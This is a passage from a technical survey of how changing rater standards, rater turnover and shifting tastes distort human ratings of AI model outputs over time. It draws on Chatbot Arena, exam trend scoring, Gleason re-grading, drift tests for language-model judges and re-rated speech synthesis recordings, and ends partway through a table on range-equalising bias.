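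The formula has no term for time. An analyst who gives each rater a single severity for the whole year assumes that nobody drifts, so any change in a returning rater's marks counts as a change in the outputs. If the analyst instead lets severity differ between January and December, the data can't show whether the raters or the outputs changed. Quality and severity enter the formula only as the difference θ − ρ, so adding 0.6 to the severity of every December rater and the quality of every December output leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Having the same people rate in both months doesn't help once their severities can change, because the two months are then like two groups of raters who share no outputs.

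A log with identified raters can still show relative changes. If one rater out of ten becomes stricter and the others do not, comparing their scores for the same December outputs will reveal the change. The log can also show that newcomers score those outputs 0.2 lower than returning raters do, which lets the analyst convert the newcomers' scores to the returning raters' scale. The log cannot show whether the returning raters use the same scale as they did in January. Having them score the same stored outputs in both months would settle this, provided the outputs have not lost value with age.

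Under the Rasch model, a leniency shift can also look like a taste shift. If every rater's severity rises by 1 log-odds unit on a two-score scale, an output that had a 50% chance of the higher score now has a 27% chance, and one that had a 95% chance now has 87%. The weaker output loses 23 percentage points and the stronger one loses 8, although raters became equally stricter towards both in log-odds. When many scores are close to the maximum, as in the summarisation data, an analyst should rule out this effect before concluding that raters' preferences changed.

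### Pairwise votes

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the size of a taste shift's effect on pairwise votes. Suppose that at date *t* raters value a response *y* at

*r*ₜ(*y*) = *q*(*y*) + *c*ₜ + *w*ₜ·*s*(*y*)

Here *q* covers the qualities that raters always value equally, *c*ₜ is their general leniency, *s* measures some feature of style such as length, and *w*ₜ is the weight they give it. The probability that they prefer *y* to *y*′ is then

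σ( *q*(*y*) − *q*(*y*′) + *w*ₜ·[*s*(*y*) − *s*(*y*′)] )

The leniency term *c*ₜ cancels, but the weight *w*ₜ remains. If one of two otherwise equally good answers is one unit longer, a weight of 0.4 gives it 60% of the votes. If the weight falls to −0.2, its share falls to 45%.

Even a small change in raters' taste might reorder the top of a leaderboard. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena by removing just 0.003% of the votes, chosen to have the greatest effect on the ranking.

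Leniency can affect the scores again when voters are allowed to call a tie. Huang and colleagues explain that Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Suppose one model wins 60 of 100 votes against another and loses 40, a gap of 0.41 on the log-odds scale. If voters later call 30 of these contests a tie, leaving 42 wins and 28 losses, the first model's share falls to 57% and the gap to 0.28, even though voters who pick a winner still choose it 60% of the time. If a site counts "both are bad" votes as ties, voters who become harder to please will push all its scores closer together even if the models don't change. Chen and colleagues found a steady rise in "both are bad" votes.

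A log that includes the text of the answers can also reveal a change in taste. An analyst can measure each answer's length and formatting, then estimate how much these features affected the votes each month. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes Chatbot Arena's "style control", which adds such measurements to every comparison. If the estimated effect of length falls over a year, raters may have tired of long answers.

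The weight can also change even if raters' taste stays the same. Suppose long answers were mostly padding in 2023 but contained more useful detail in 2025. Voters who care only about useful detail would appear to have come to prefer longer answers. To interpret the change as a change in taste, the analyst must assume that length had the same relationship to an answer's unmeasured qualities in both years.

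### Reference models

Votes determine only the differences between models' scores, so a leaderboard has to hold one model's score fixed. Huang and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena fixes the score of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v0.1 at 1,114.

Fixing one model's score makes scores comparable over time only if voters' opinion of that model stays constant. Suppose the fixed model, the reference, has a score of 0 and two other models have 0.5 and 1.0 on the log-odds scale. Voters then tire of a habit that only the reference has, such as a long preamble, and its log-odds of winning fall by 0.3 against each of the other models. Because the leaderboard keeps the reference at 0, the other two rise to 0.8 and 1.3 and seem to have improved, although neither has changed.

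The site could detect that raters have come to dislike a habit of the reference model if it kept several unchanged models in service. The reference model's rating would fall relative to the others, while the gaps between the others' ratings would stay the same. But if all the old models share the habit, their ratings fall together and newer models appear to have improved.

Errors can also accumulate when each model is compared only with the models just before and after it. Suppose successive models are equally good except in style, and voters always prefer the current style to the previous one by 0.3. After five generations, the newest model is rated 1.5 above the reference, implying it would win 82% of votes between the two. But if the newest model has returned to the reference's exact style, the two would split the votes evenly. Direct votes between old and new models would correct the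 error, but sites have reasons to collect few of them. Zhao and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena favours newly introduced models when choosing which pairs to show, along with pairs whose relative strength is uncertain.

An old model kept in service writes new answers to new prompts, so a change in its results may come from the prompts. Suppose it wins 50% of its votes against a newer model on easy prompts and 20% on hard ones. If the share of hard prompts rises from 20% to 40%, its overall win rate falls from 44% to 38%, even though neither the models nor the voters' standards have changed. The voters may also be different people, drawn by a new feature or press coverage. Storing the old model's outputs solves the problem of changing prompts, because later raters see the same answers to the same prompts, but those raters may still be different people.

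### Giving old votes less weight

Developers who train on votes from several years can allow for changing preferences without finding out what caused them. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, start from a dynamic Bradley–Terry model, in which the value of a response depends on the date:

P(*y* preferred to *y*′ at date *t*) = σ( *r*(*x*, *y*, *t*) − *r*(*x*, *y*′, *t*) )

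They combine this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Their version, non-stationary DPO, is meant to fit preferences at the current date *T*. It multiplies the training loss for a vote at date *t* by γ^(*T* − *t* − 1), where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With monthly steps and γ = 0.95, a vote from the most recent month has a weight of 1, and a vote from a year earlier has a weight of 0.54.

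Son and colleagues' model treats all change as a change in preferences. They assume that the mix of prompts is constant and that the total change in preferences is below some limit. They mention new information, a different audience and social influence as possible causes, but the formula does not distinguish between them. An answer that has become false, a new group of raters and a change of mind among existing raters would all appear as a change in *r*.

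To test the method, Son and colleagues simulated drift. In some experiments they labelled responses with one reward model for the earlier dates and another for the later ones, switching either suddenly or gradually. Non-stationary DPO did better than ordinary DPO when preferences changed, and equally well when they did not. These results show that the method can cope with drift, but provide no evidence that human raters' preferences drift. Applying the method successfully to a real log would not provide that evidence either. Recent votes may predict the next month's votes better simply because they concern similar prompts and models, or come from the same people.

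### Votes between related models

All these uses of pairwise votes rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If one model usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the formula's scores determine how often the first should beat the third. Bakshi and colleagues tested this prediction on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024 and found that it fails for related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes that picked a winner, but the formula predicted 60.3% from their results against the same other opponents.

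Bakshi and colleagues measured the discrepancy by adding a multiplier *k* to the formula:

log-odds that *i* beats *j* = *k* · (score of *i* − score of *j*)

The multiplier *k* is 1 by definition for unrelated models. It was 1.37 (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76) for two versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes within one generation, and 1.12 for other pairs of models from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Each of these estimates is less certain, but together they are inconsistent with the plain formula.

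A likely reason is that related models give similar answers, so voters judge them on the few details that differ. The better model then wins more consistently than it would against a model with a quite different style, where personal taste matters more. Voters may also differ in how much they like features the related models share, and the votes can't separate the two explanations.

Changing taste doesn't seem to explain the effect. Bakshi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a separate score for each model in each week, which allows any model to gain or lose favour over time. The multipliers were almost the same, at 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13. The size of the effect depends on how the analyst counts ties. The multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06 when a tie counted as half a win, as in Chatbot Arena's method.

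Allowing for this effect hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, because about 89% of votes compare unrelated models. The largest change in any model's score was 8 points. But developers often want to compare a new version with its predecessor, and the leaderboard's scores understate how often the better version wins those comparisons. A change in opponents could also be mistaken for a change in taste. If a new version is compared mostly with its own predecessor at first and later mostly with models from other companies, its estimated score may change even though its answers and the voters' preferences stay the same.

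Direct votes between the two versions avoid the problem. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate one version's win rate against another to within 3 percentage points. If the votes come from the same period, voters also judge both versions by the same standards, so a shift in standards over time can't favour either. The result shows which version today's voters prefer, though voters a year ago might have chosen differently.

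### Using a second measure

Some logs contain another sign of how satisfied raters were, besides the ratings. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) uses such a sign to study an online marketplace where employers hire remote workers and rate them from 1 to 5 stars. The share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Either employers had become more satisfied, perhaps because the workers or the matching had improved, or they were giving more stars for the same level of satisfaction.

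Employers also wrote comments. Filippas and colleagues trained a statistical model on comments from a short early period to predict the number of stars from the text, then applied it to all later comments. The part of the rise that the comments do not predict is their estimate of inflation:

inflation = average actual rating − average rating predicted from the comments

Actual ratings rose from 3.96 in early 2006 to 4.86 in early 2016, while the predicted average reached only 4.25. Filippas and colleagues calculate that this difference of 0.61 is 67.7% of the total rise. In a simpler check, they compared the ratings that accompanied the same words in different years. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

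The method assumes that a comment of a given tone reflects the same satisfaction in both periods. Filippas and colleagues argue that their figure is too low if written praise has also become inflated, so that "great" now describes work that was once "good". If employers' language instead became more restrained while their satisfaction stayed the same, the comments would predict too low a rating, and the method would show inflation where there was none.

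Noise in the comments creates another difficulty. A brief comment reveals only part of what an employer thought, and a model that predicts ratings from an imperfect signal keeps its predictions close to the average, so when satisfaction rises, the predictions rise by less. If the predictions captured only half of any true change, the predicted rise of 0.29 would mean a true rise of 0.58, leaving 0.32, or about 36% of the total, for inflation. Filippas and colleagues' calculation gives a lower limit on inflation only if the predictions are not too low on average, and in this case they would be.

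In *Reputation in the Long-Run*, an earlier version of their 2022 article, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017) attributed at least 35–45% of the rise in ratings to lower standards. In the abstract of the published article, they attribute "much of" the rise to inflation but give no figure.

Private ratings give stronger evidence of the direction of the change. For nine months from June 2014, employers also told the platform in confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, how likely they were to recommend the worker. Private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly, and by the end the two had moved apart by 3.5 percentage points relative to their starting values. Better work can't easily explain both movements. In March 2015 the platform announced that it would show averages of the private ratings on workers' profiles. Those ratings began to rise at once, while the tone of the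 comments changed little.

Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers did not want to harm a worker's prospects, and that a mediocre rating did more harm as perfect ratings became common. People who rate a model's answers have less reason to worry about this, but Janssen and Ribar (2025), in *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, found a similar pattern in ratings of a product. In about 5.45 million English-language reviews from Vivino, a wine website, the average rating rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while the rating predicted from the text stayed at about 3.76. Reviewers with many followers, whom Janssen and Ribar treated as experts, raised their ratings by 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the others. Here too, a text model insensitive to quality would miss part of a real improvement.

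A developer could ask raters of model outputs to explain their scores and apply the same method. If a model trained on January's comments predicted an average score of 6.3 for December, and the raters gave 6.6, the developer would attribute the 0.3 difference to raters becoming more generous. But the language of the comments may also change, especially if raters start drafting them with a language model.

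Some tasks have a measure that does not depend on anyone's wording, such as whether a program passes a fixed set of tests. If raters give lower scores in December than in January to programs that pass the same tests, the raters' standards may have risen. To conclude that they have, the developer would still have to assume that the December programs are as good as the January ones in ways the tests do not cover, such as readability.

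## Frozen sets re-scored by later raters: exams and pathology

Most developers never have today's raters score last year's outputs, and comments and test results are substitutes for those scores. Large exam programmes do collect them. When they reuse a question that students answer in writing, they need to know whether the current markers apply the same standard as the previous ones, so they store some of the old answers and have the current markers score them again. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) call this *trend scoring* in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. The stored answers are a *frozen anchor set*, a set of outputs that stays unchanged and that raters score again later.

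### Estimating the shift and correcting for it

The estimate of the shift in standards is a difference between two averages of the same outputs:

shift = (December average of stored outputs) − (January average of stored outputs)

Subtracting the shift converts the new outputs' average to January's standards:

corrected average = (December average of new outputs) − shift

Suppose a developer picked five of January's answers at random, stored them, and mixed them into December's work.

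| Stored answer | January | December | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Average | 6.0 | 5.4 | −0.6 |

The new outputs averaged 6.6 in December, so their corrected average is 6.6 + 0.6 = 7.2, which is 1.2 points above the old outputs' average.

A real set needs far more than five answers, but even this one shows why the same answers should be scored on both dates. The standard error of the shift is 0.24 points. It would be 0.93 if the December scores had come from five other January answers with the same spread, because differences in quality between the two groups of answers would add to the noise.

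The estimate covers rater drift and rater turnover together, which is enough for correcting an average.

Exam programmes also use rescored answers for equating, which means adjusting scores from two versions of a test to make them comparable. Kim, Walker and McHale (2008), in *Comparisons Among Designs for Equating Constructed-Response Tests*, found that a rescored anchor led to about as much error as an equivalent-groups design, which relies on the two groups of students being equally able. A developer can't use an equivalent-groups design to measure progress, because that would mean assuming the new outputs are as good as the old ones.

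### What the correction assumes

Stored answers must not lose value with age. If 0.2 of the 0.6-point fall comes from outdated facts, the shift in standards is only −0.4, and the corrected average is 7.0.

Raters also must not know which answers are old. A rater who remembers giving an answer a 7 may repeat the score to be consistent, which hides drift. A rater who recognises an older model's style may mark the answer down for that reason alone.

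Exam companies hide stored answers among new ones to check markers during a single exam season. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) describes English tests that about 1.7 million American students took in spring 2017. Answers that experts had already scored made up 5% of the markers' work, and nothing distinguished them from the rest. The 1,329 markers gave these answers 644,670 scores, which differed from the experts' by an average of 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 2. The markers' accuracy as a group did not change over time, although individuals varied from day to day.

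This is weak evidence about slow drift, because scores came on average only 16 days after the marker's first score. The study also measured the size of each error but not its direction, so a group that went from slightly too generous to equally too strict would have looked stable.

The hardest assumption to defend is that raters' standards shifted by the same amount for the new outputs as for the stored ones. In the earlier example of cited sources, the shift was −0.6 for the stored outputs, which cited one source, but −0.3 for the new ones, which cited two. The correction gives the new outputs 7.2, but January's raters would have given them 6.9. If a few of the stored outputs cite two sources, the developer can estimate the shift for those separately and use that shift to correct the new scores.

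No such remedy exists for a feature that none of the old outputs had. Suppose the new model adds an interactive chart to its answers, which no model could do in January. The chart might have delighted or distracted January's raters, and its novelty may have worn off by December. The stored outputs can't show how much opinions of charts changed. The developer can freeze some of December's outputs and track opinions from then on, but can't recover what raters would have thought in January.

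The set should also cover the whole range of quality. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) describes a question on which few students earned the top score the first time, so a sample that mirrors the original scores contains almost no top answers. If students do better the next time and many earn the top score, the programme will have little data for checking how markers award it. Developers should expect the same problem, because they are trying to produce outputs better than any in the stored set.

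If a company issues new rating instructions in July, its December raters apply them to old and new outputs alike. Subtracting the shift in the old outputs' scores still removes the effect of the instructions, provided they affect both kinds of output equally. But the company can no longer attribute the whole shift to the raters, which would require the same instructions, scale, screen layout and workload on both rating dates. Treating old and new outputs differently in December is worse, because it makes the correction unreliable. For example, raters who score all the old outputs in a separate batch on a Friday afternoon may judge them more harshly than the new ones.

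### How the choice of old answers can create a shift

The developer in the example chose the stored answers at random. Exam programmes often take equal numbers of answers from each original score, so that rare scores are well represented. Others follow the original distribution of scores or combine the two approaches. Donoghue and Sgammato report that the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large American testing programme, combines the two, partly to have enough examples of rare scores to find and correct markers' mistakes.

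Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, show that sampling answers by their original score can distort the two statistics that programmes usually calculate. One is exact agreement, the share of answers that receive the same score both times. The other is the t-statistic, the difference between the two average scores divided by its standard error.

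A numerical example from McClellan and colleagues shows how this happens. Markers score a question 0 or 1, and 80% of answers earn a 1. A second marker, scoring the same answers on the same occasion, gives a 1 to 90% of the answers first scored 1 and to 40% of those first scored 0. Suppose later markers give 1s at these same rates, so standards have not shifted. The first three rows below come from McClellan and colleagues, and the last applies the same percentages to an even sample.

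| Share of sample with an original 1 | Original average | Later average | Apparent shift | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in the full set | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 84% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 87% |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 | 81% |
| 50%, an even sample | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.15 | 75% |

The cause is regression to the mean. Any single score is partly luck, and some answers got a 0 only because the marker was harsh. In the full set, 8% of answers move up on the second scoring (40% of the 20% with a 0) and 8% move down (10% of the 80% with a 1), so the average stays the same. In the even sample, 20% move up and 5% move down.

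With 200 answers, the even sample gives a t-statistic of about 4.5, which an analyst would normally treat as overwhelming evidence that markers had become more generous. The even sample can also hide a real change. Suppose later markers give a 1 to 75% of the answers that previously got a 1 and to 25% of those that got a 0. The even sample's average stays at 0.50, although the full set's average would fall from 0.80 to 0.65.

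Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, doesn't solve the problem. In the first three rows of the table it is 0.50, 0.41 and 0.525, even though the markers behave identically in all three.

A developer can make the same mistake by freezing only its highest-rated outputs as examples of good work. Some of them got high ratings by luck, so their average rating will fall when anyone rates them again, and the raters will seem to have become stricter.

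Donoghue and colleagues find that reweighting corrects the expected values. In the even sample, the analyst gives answers originally scored 1 a total weight of 0.8 and the others 0.2, matching their shares of the full set. The later average becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, and exact agreement returns to 84%.

The usual significance tests may still be invalid after reweighting, because they assume a random sample. With 100 answers at each original score, the usual formula gives the reweighted shift a standard error of 0.028, close to the correct value of 0.026. With 180 answers originally scored 0 and 20 originally scored 1, the formula still gives 0.028, but the correct value is 0.054. The formula doesn't account for those 20 answers carrying 80% of the weight, which makes the result more subject to chance.

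### Tests that allow for the sampling

Donoghue and Sgammato avoid the problem by using a second score from the original occasion. Among the answers whose first score was 0, they compare the second marker's scores with those of the later markers. They repeat this for each possible first score and combine the results. In the example, 40% of the answers with a first score of 0 earned a 1 from the second marker. If 40% also earn a 1 from the later markers, the marking has not changed, however many zeros the sample contains. A developer can do the same by having two people rate each output in January, choosing the frozen set by the first rating, and using the second as the baseline.

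They also test Cliff's *d*, which uses only the order of the scores, since the step from 1 to 2 on a marking scale may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5. To calculate it, they pair every later score with every second score from the original occasion. *d* is the share of pairs in which the later score is higher minus the share in which it is lower. If the later score is higher in 30% of pairs and lower in 45%, *d* is −0.15.

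Donoghue and Sgammato simulated 78,750 combinations of sample size, sampling plan, scale and drift, 1,000 times each. When standards had not changed, the ordinary paired tests gave far too many false alarms with even samples and generally too many with mixed ones. The new tests gave false alarms in about 1% to 2% of cases on average, whatever the sampling plan. They usually detected large shifts, but with only 50 answers they often missed moderate ones. The ordinal versions did almost as well as those based on averages.

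The simulated changes applied to all answers through a single measure of quality, so the results don't show how well the tests would detect a shift in taste. Such a shift could raise the scores of some stored outputs and lower those of others, and the combined test might find nothing because the changes cancel. The developer would have to check for shifts within separate groups, such as long and short outputs.

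### What exam programmes do about drift

When rescoring reveals a problem, a programme can retrain its markers. Donoghue and Sgammato write that if the change in scoring would bias comparisons, the programme can also treat the question as a different one on each occasion, so that it no longer links the two sets of results, or in extreme cases drop it from the later test.

For a developer, the first of these means starting a new series of ratings in December and giving up the comparison with January on that criterion. Dropping a criterion makes sense if the others still cover what the developer wants to measure. Retraining raters is harder to justify than in exams, where a marking guide defines the right standard. If raters have simply grown tired of cheerful opening lines, there is no comparable standard for retraining them to like those lines again.

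Drift among trained markers may be small. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, by the scoring company Measurement Incorporated, describes the company's own study, published in 2019. Essay markers became slightly stricter or moderately more lenient over time, depending on the trait. The cumulative effect was less than one point on tests whose scales span 432 to 582 points. The company has an interest in reporting stable scoring, and raters of model outputs often have looser criteria and less training. Still, opposite shifts on different traits can be hidden in an overall score, which is a reason to calculate the shift for each criterion separately.

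### Old biopsies under new eyes

Pathologists keep their slides, so a later colleague can grade the same tissue. They grade prostate cancer with the Gleason score, which is the sum of two grades from 1 to 5, one for each of the two main patterns of cells in a sample. A higher score indicates a more aggressive tumour. Scores rose over the years, which could reflect a change in the tumours or in how pathologists graded them.

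For *Prostate cancer and the Will Rogers phenomenon* (2005), Albertsen, Hanley and colleagues assembled the records of 1,858 men from Connecticut and a nearby town in Rhode Island who had biopsies between 1990 and 1992, according to UConn Health Center. About twelve years later, one pathologist graded the slides again. The group's own account in Urology Times describes this pathologist as experienced and as having worked extensively with Gleason, who devised the score.

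The average score rose from 5.95 to 6.8. According to BJU International, 55% of the samples received a higher score than before, 14% a lower one and 31% the same. The tumours on the slides could not have become more aggressive in storage, so the rise came from a change in how raters read the slides.

The new scores also made the patients' survival look better. Albertsen and colleagues calculated death rates from prostate cancer, adjusted for Gleason score. The rate was 2.08 deaths per 100 person-years (for instance, 100 men followed for one year) with the original scores and 1.50 with the new ones. This was an apparent improvement of 28%, although the men and their deaths were the same.

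An example shows how this is possible. Suppose 11 of 100 men with low scores die, and 40 of 100 men with high scores die. A stricter pathologist moves 25 men from the low group to the high group, including 5 of the 11 who die.

| | Original reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among men with low scores | 11 of 100 (11%) | 6 of 75 (8%) |
| Deaths among men with high scores | 40 of 100 (40%) | 45 of 125 (36%) |
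| All deaths | 51 of 200 (25.5%) | 51 of 200 (25.5%) |

The death rate falls in both groups because the men who move are at greater risk than those who stay in the low group, but at less risk than those already in the high group. If an analyst adjusts for score by weighting the groups equally, the adjusted rate falls from 25.5% to 22%. This effect is called the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the comedian's joke about migrants who raised the average intelligence of both the state they left and the state they moved to.

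Ratings of model outputs can mislead in the same way if a developer uses them to sort outputs into groups. Suppose the developer reports separate factual error rates for answers rated "good" and answers rated "poor". If raters become stricter, borderline answers move from "good" to "poor", and the error rate can fall in both groups without any model making fewer mistakes.

The scores changed when the slides were re-read, but the re-reading can't separate the effect of a different reader from the effect of a later date. The original scores came from routine diagnosis in the early 1990s and the later ones from a single expert, who might have scored the slides just as high in 1991. The difference could therefore be partly due to turnover rather than drift. According to a UConn Health Center news release, two other pathologists reviewed samples of the slides and also scored them higher than the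 original readings had, so one unusually strict reader is a less likely explanation.

Semsarian, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, reviewed four studies that compared readings of the same slides at different times, and also found consistent evidence of a shift. In the most recent study, 66% of cases from 1985 to 1995 received a higher grade when re-read and 3% a lower one. But that study applied contemporary diagnostic criteria, so the result may reflect changes in the official rules as well as in pathologists' habits.

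Albertsen suggested that pathologists had become reluctant to give a biopsy a low score because the whole tumour, when surgeons later removed it, often turned out to deserve a higher one. If so, the newer standard may be more accurate, and converting today's scores to the 1991 standard would bring back an old error. In Urology Times' *Decade long Gleason shift may influence study conclusions*, he advised anyone comparing new patients with historical ones to have the old slides read again.

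That advice also avoids the hardest assumption in the exam correction. If December's raters score both sets of outputs, a developer can compare the sets by December's standards without guessing how January's raters would have judged a feature that did not yet exist.

### Detecting a change while ratings continue

Trend scoring compares two occasions, but a company that monitors outputs continuously wants to know about a change as soon as possible. Many companies now use a language model as a judge, and its provider may update it without notice. If scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter.

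*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) adapts the frozen set to this problem. Before monitoring begins, the company collects a fixed set of human-rated outputs, called anchors. While the judge scores new outputs, the company regularly gives it an anchor and records the gap between its score and the human rating. A decline in the product can't alter the anchors or their human ratings, so a lasting change in the gap must come from the judge.

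Checking for a change after every score makes a false alarm more likely, because a conventional test with a 5% risk of one has that risk each time someone runs it. Li found that repeating such a test after every anchor gave a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's test is *anytime-valid*, which means that the company can check it as often as it likes and stop whenever it wants. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each anchor changes it:

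new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ · (baseline gap − observed gap)]

Li rescales the gaps to lie between 0 and 1. The size of the bet, λ, may depend only on earlier anchors. This is a bet that the judge has become stricter, and reversing the sign gives a bet that it has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the expression in square brackets averages 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain, and the probability that wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With five rating criteria and two directions there are ten bets, so the overall risk of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long monitoring lasts.

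Suppose the baseline gap is 0.5, λ is 1, and a stricter judge produces a gap of 0.4 every time. Each anchor multiplies wealth by 1.1, so wealth passes 100 after 49 anchors. If one anchor follows every five new outputs, the alarm goes off after about 245 new outputs.

A second test checks whether the scores of new outputs have fallen. If only this test raises an alarm, the verdict is that the system changed. If the test on the anchors raises an alarm first, or within a set waiting period after the second test does, the verdict is that the judge changed. The waiting period matters because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new outputs, which may set off the second test first.

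Li simulated streams of 1,200 outputs from a collection of assistant answers and a collection of summaries, with 200 anchors and 60 streams for each condition. When a real, slightly more lenient model replaced the judge, the verdict was correct in all 60 streams of answers and 50 of the 60 streams of summaries. It was hardly possible for the verdict to attribute the change to the system here, because the second test detects only falling scores.

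Telling the judge to be stricter was a harder test. With a waiting period of 300 outputs, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of answers and in all 120 streams of summaries. In half of these streams, the system had also become worse. Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict there, because a changed judge can't give reliable evidence about the system. The company therefore has to investigate the system separately.

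Too few anchors can make the verdict misleading. In another simulation with a stricter judge, Li used only 50 anchors, presented them a quarter as often, and set a waiting period of 50 outputs. The method wrongly attributed a change in the judge to the system in 48 of 60 streams of answers.

The method also treats the stored human ratings as a permanent standard. If people's taste changes while the judge stays the same, the gap between the judge and the stored ratings doesn't change, so the method raises no alarm. It does raise one if the company updates the judge to match people's new taste, even though the judge now agrees better with the people it stands in for. Li recommends refreshing the anchors periodically if the standard of quality changes.

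A developer could run the same test on human raters by using their scores in place of the judge's and the pool's average January rating of each anchor as the baseline. An alarm would then indicate a shift in the raters' standards. The betting mathematics would be the same, but several of its conditions are harder to meet with people.

Human raters remember outputs they have already scored, unlike an automated judge, which scores each one afresh. Li draws anchors at random with replacement, so if one person rated 200 draws from a set of 200, about a quarter of the anchors would come up at least twice. A developer should show each anchor to a given rater only once, or leave long gaps between repeats.

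Raters also tire, and some are harsher than others. The test requires the expected gap to equal the baseline at every step while standards are unchanged. If raters are harsher at the end of a shift, or one severe rater scores twenty anchors in a row, the test may signal a change when there has been no lasting change in the pool. Assigning each anchor to a random rater at a random point in a shift would reduce this problem, as would collecting the baseline the same way.

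The most serious difficulty is that human raters see the anchors among new outputs, and better new outputs can make an old one look worse by comparison, which is called a context effect. An improvement in the model could then lower the anchors' ratings, and anyone relying on the test would mistake the drop for a change in the raters' taste.

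## Old machine outputs rated again: speech and translation

The most thorough evidence on how new raters judge old machine outputs comes from speech synthesis, the production of artificial speech by computer. Researchers have kept recordings from more than a decade of systems and played them to new listeners. Some old systems scored a full point lower than before on a five-point scale, but at least part of such a drop can come from the other recordings in the test.

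The usual measure in this field is the *mean opinion score* (MOS). Listeners hear one recording at a time and rate how good or natural it sounds, usually from 1 to 5. A system's MOS is the average of all the ratings its recordings receive.

Many of the old recordings come from the Blizzard Challenge, which began in 2005. Each year, teams build synthetic voices from the same recordings of a human speaker, and listeners judge the results. King and Karaiskos (2009), in *The Blizzard Challenge 2009*, warn against comparing scores from different years, because listeners adjust how they use the scale to the range of recordings they hear. Including natural speech can fix the top of the scale, but listeners can calibrate the rest only against the other systems in the test. For this reason, the organisers kept one team's scores in the results when it asked to withdraw after the listening test. They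 also entered three older systems as benchmarks. King and Karaiskos suggest that a new system's rank relative to these benchmarks may be comparable from year to year.

### One test for 187 systems

*How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021) put many years of recordings into a single listening test. The recordings came from six Blizzard Challenges from 2008 to 2016 and three Voice Conversion Challenges, in which teams make one speaker's voice sound like another's. Cooper and Yamagishi added recordings from ESPnet, an open-source speech toolkit. The test covered 187 systems, counting natural speech. Each of 304 listeners heard one recording from every system and rated it from 1 to 5.

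The table compares the systems' new scores with their original ones. The root-mean-square difference is the square root of the average squared change in score across systems.

| Source of recordings | Correlation | Root-mean-square difference |
|---|---|---|
| Blizzard 2008 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Blizzard 2009 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Blizzard 2010 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Blizzard 2011 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Blizzard 2013 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
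| Blizzard 2016 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Voice Conversion 2016 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Voice Conversion 2018 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Voice Conversion 2020 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| ESPnet | 0.99 | 0.09 |

The high correlations mean that systems that did well in their original test also did well in the new one. They don't show whether the level of the scores changed. Suppose three systems originally scored 2, 3 and 4. If they now score 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the correlation is 1 and the root-mean-square difference is 0.5. Both figures are the same if the systems now score 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. So we can't tell from the table whether the new listeners were stricter or more generous than the original listeners.

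The age of the recordings doesn't explain the differences well. Ratings of the two newest sets changed least, as we would expect if standards had shifted steadily, but ratings of the voices from 2018 changed more than twice as much as ratings of those from 2008.

Several other things changed along with the date. The 2021 listeners were all native speakers of Japanese, while those who rated the English voices in 2009 included paid British students, speech experts and volunteers. The labels on the scale ran from "completely unnatural" to "completely natural" in 2009, and from "very bad" to "very good" in 2021. Cooper and Yamagishi also reduced all the recordings to the same sampling rate and volume, so some may have sounded slightly different from the originals. Listeners in 2021 also heard each voice among systems from every other challenge, including voice-conversion systems that took all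 the lowest places.

Cooper and Yamagishi attribute the differences in level to context, which is plausible given what King and Karaiskos observed. But Cooper and Yamagishi's design can't separate the effect of the other recordings from the effects of the date, the listeners' language and the labels.

### Spreading ratings over the range on offer

Listeners tend to use the whole scale whatever the range of quality in the test, which is called *range-equalising bias*. Suppose they always gave the worst system a 1 and the best a 5, and spaced the others in proportion to their quality. The table shows how the scores of three old systems would change if the test also included a much better one.

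| | Quality | Score without the modern system | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Old system B | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Old system C | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Modern system | 10 | – | 5 |

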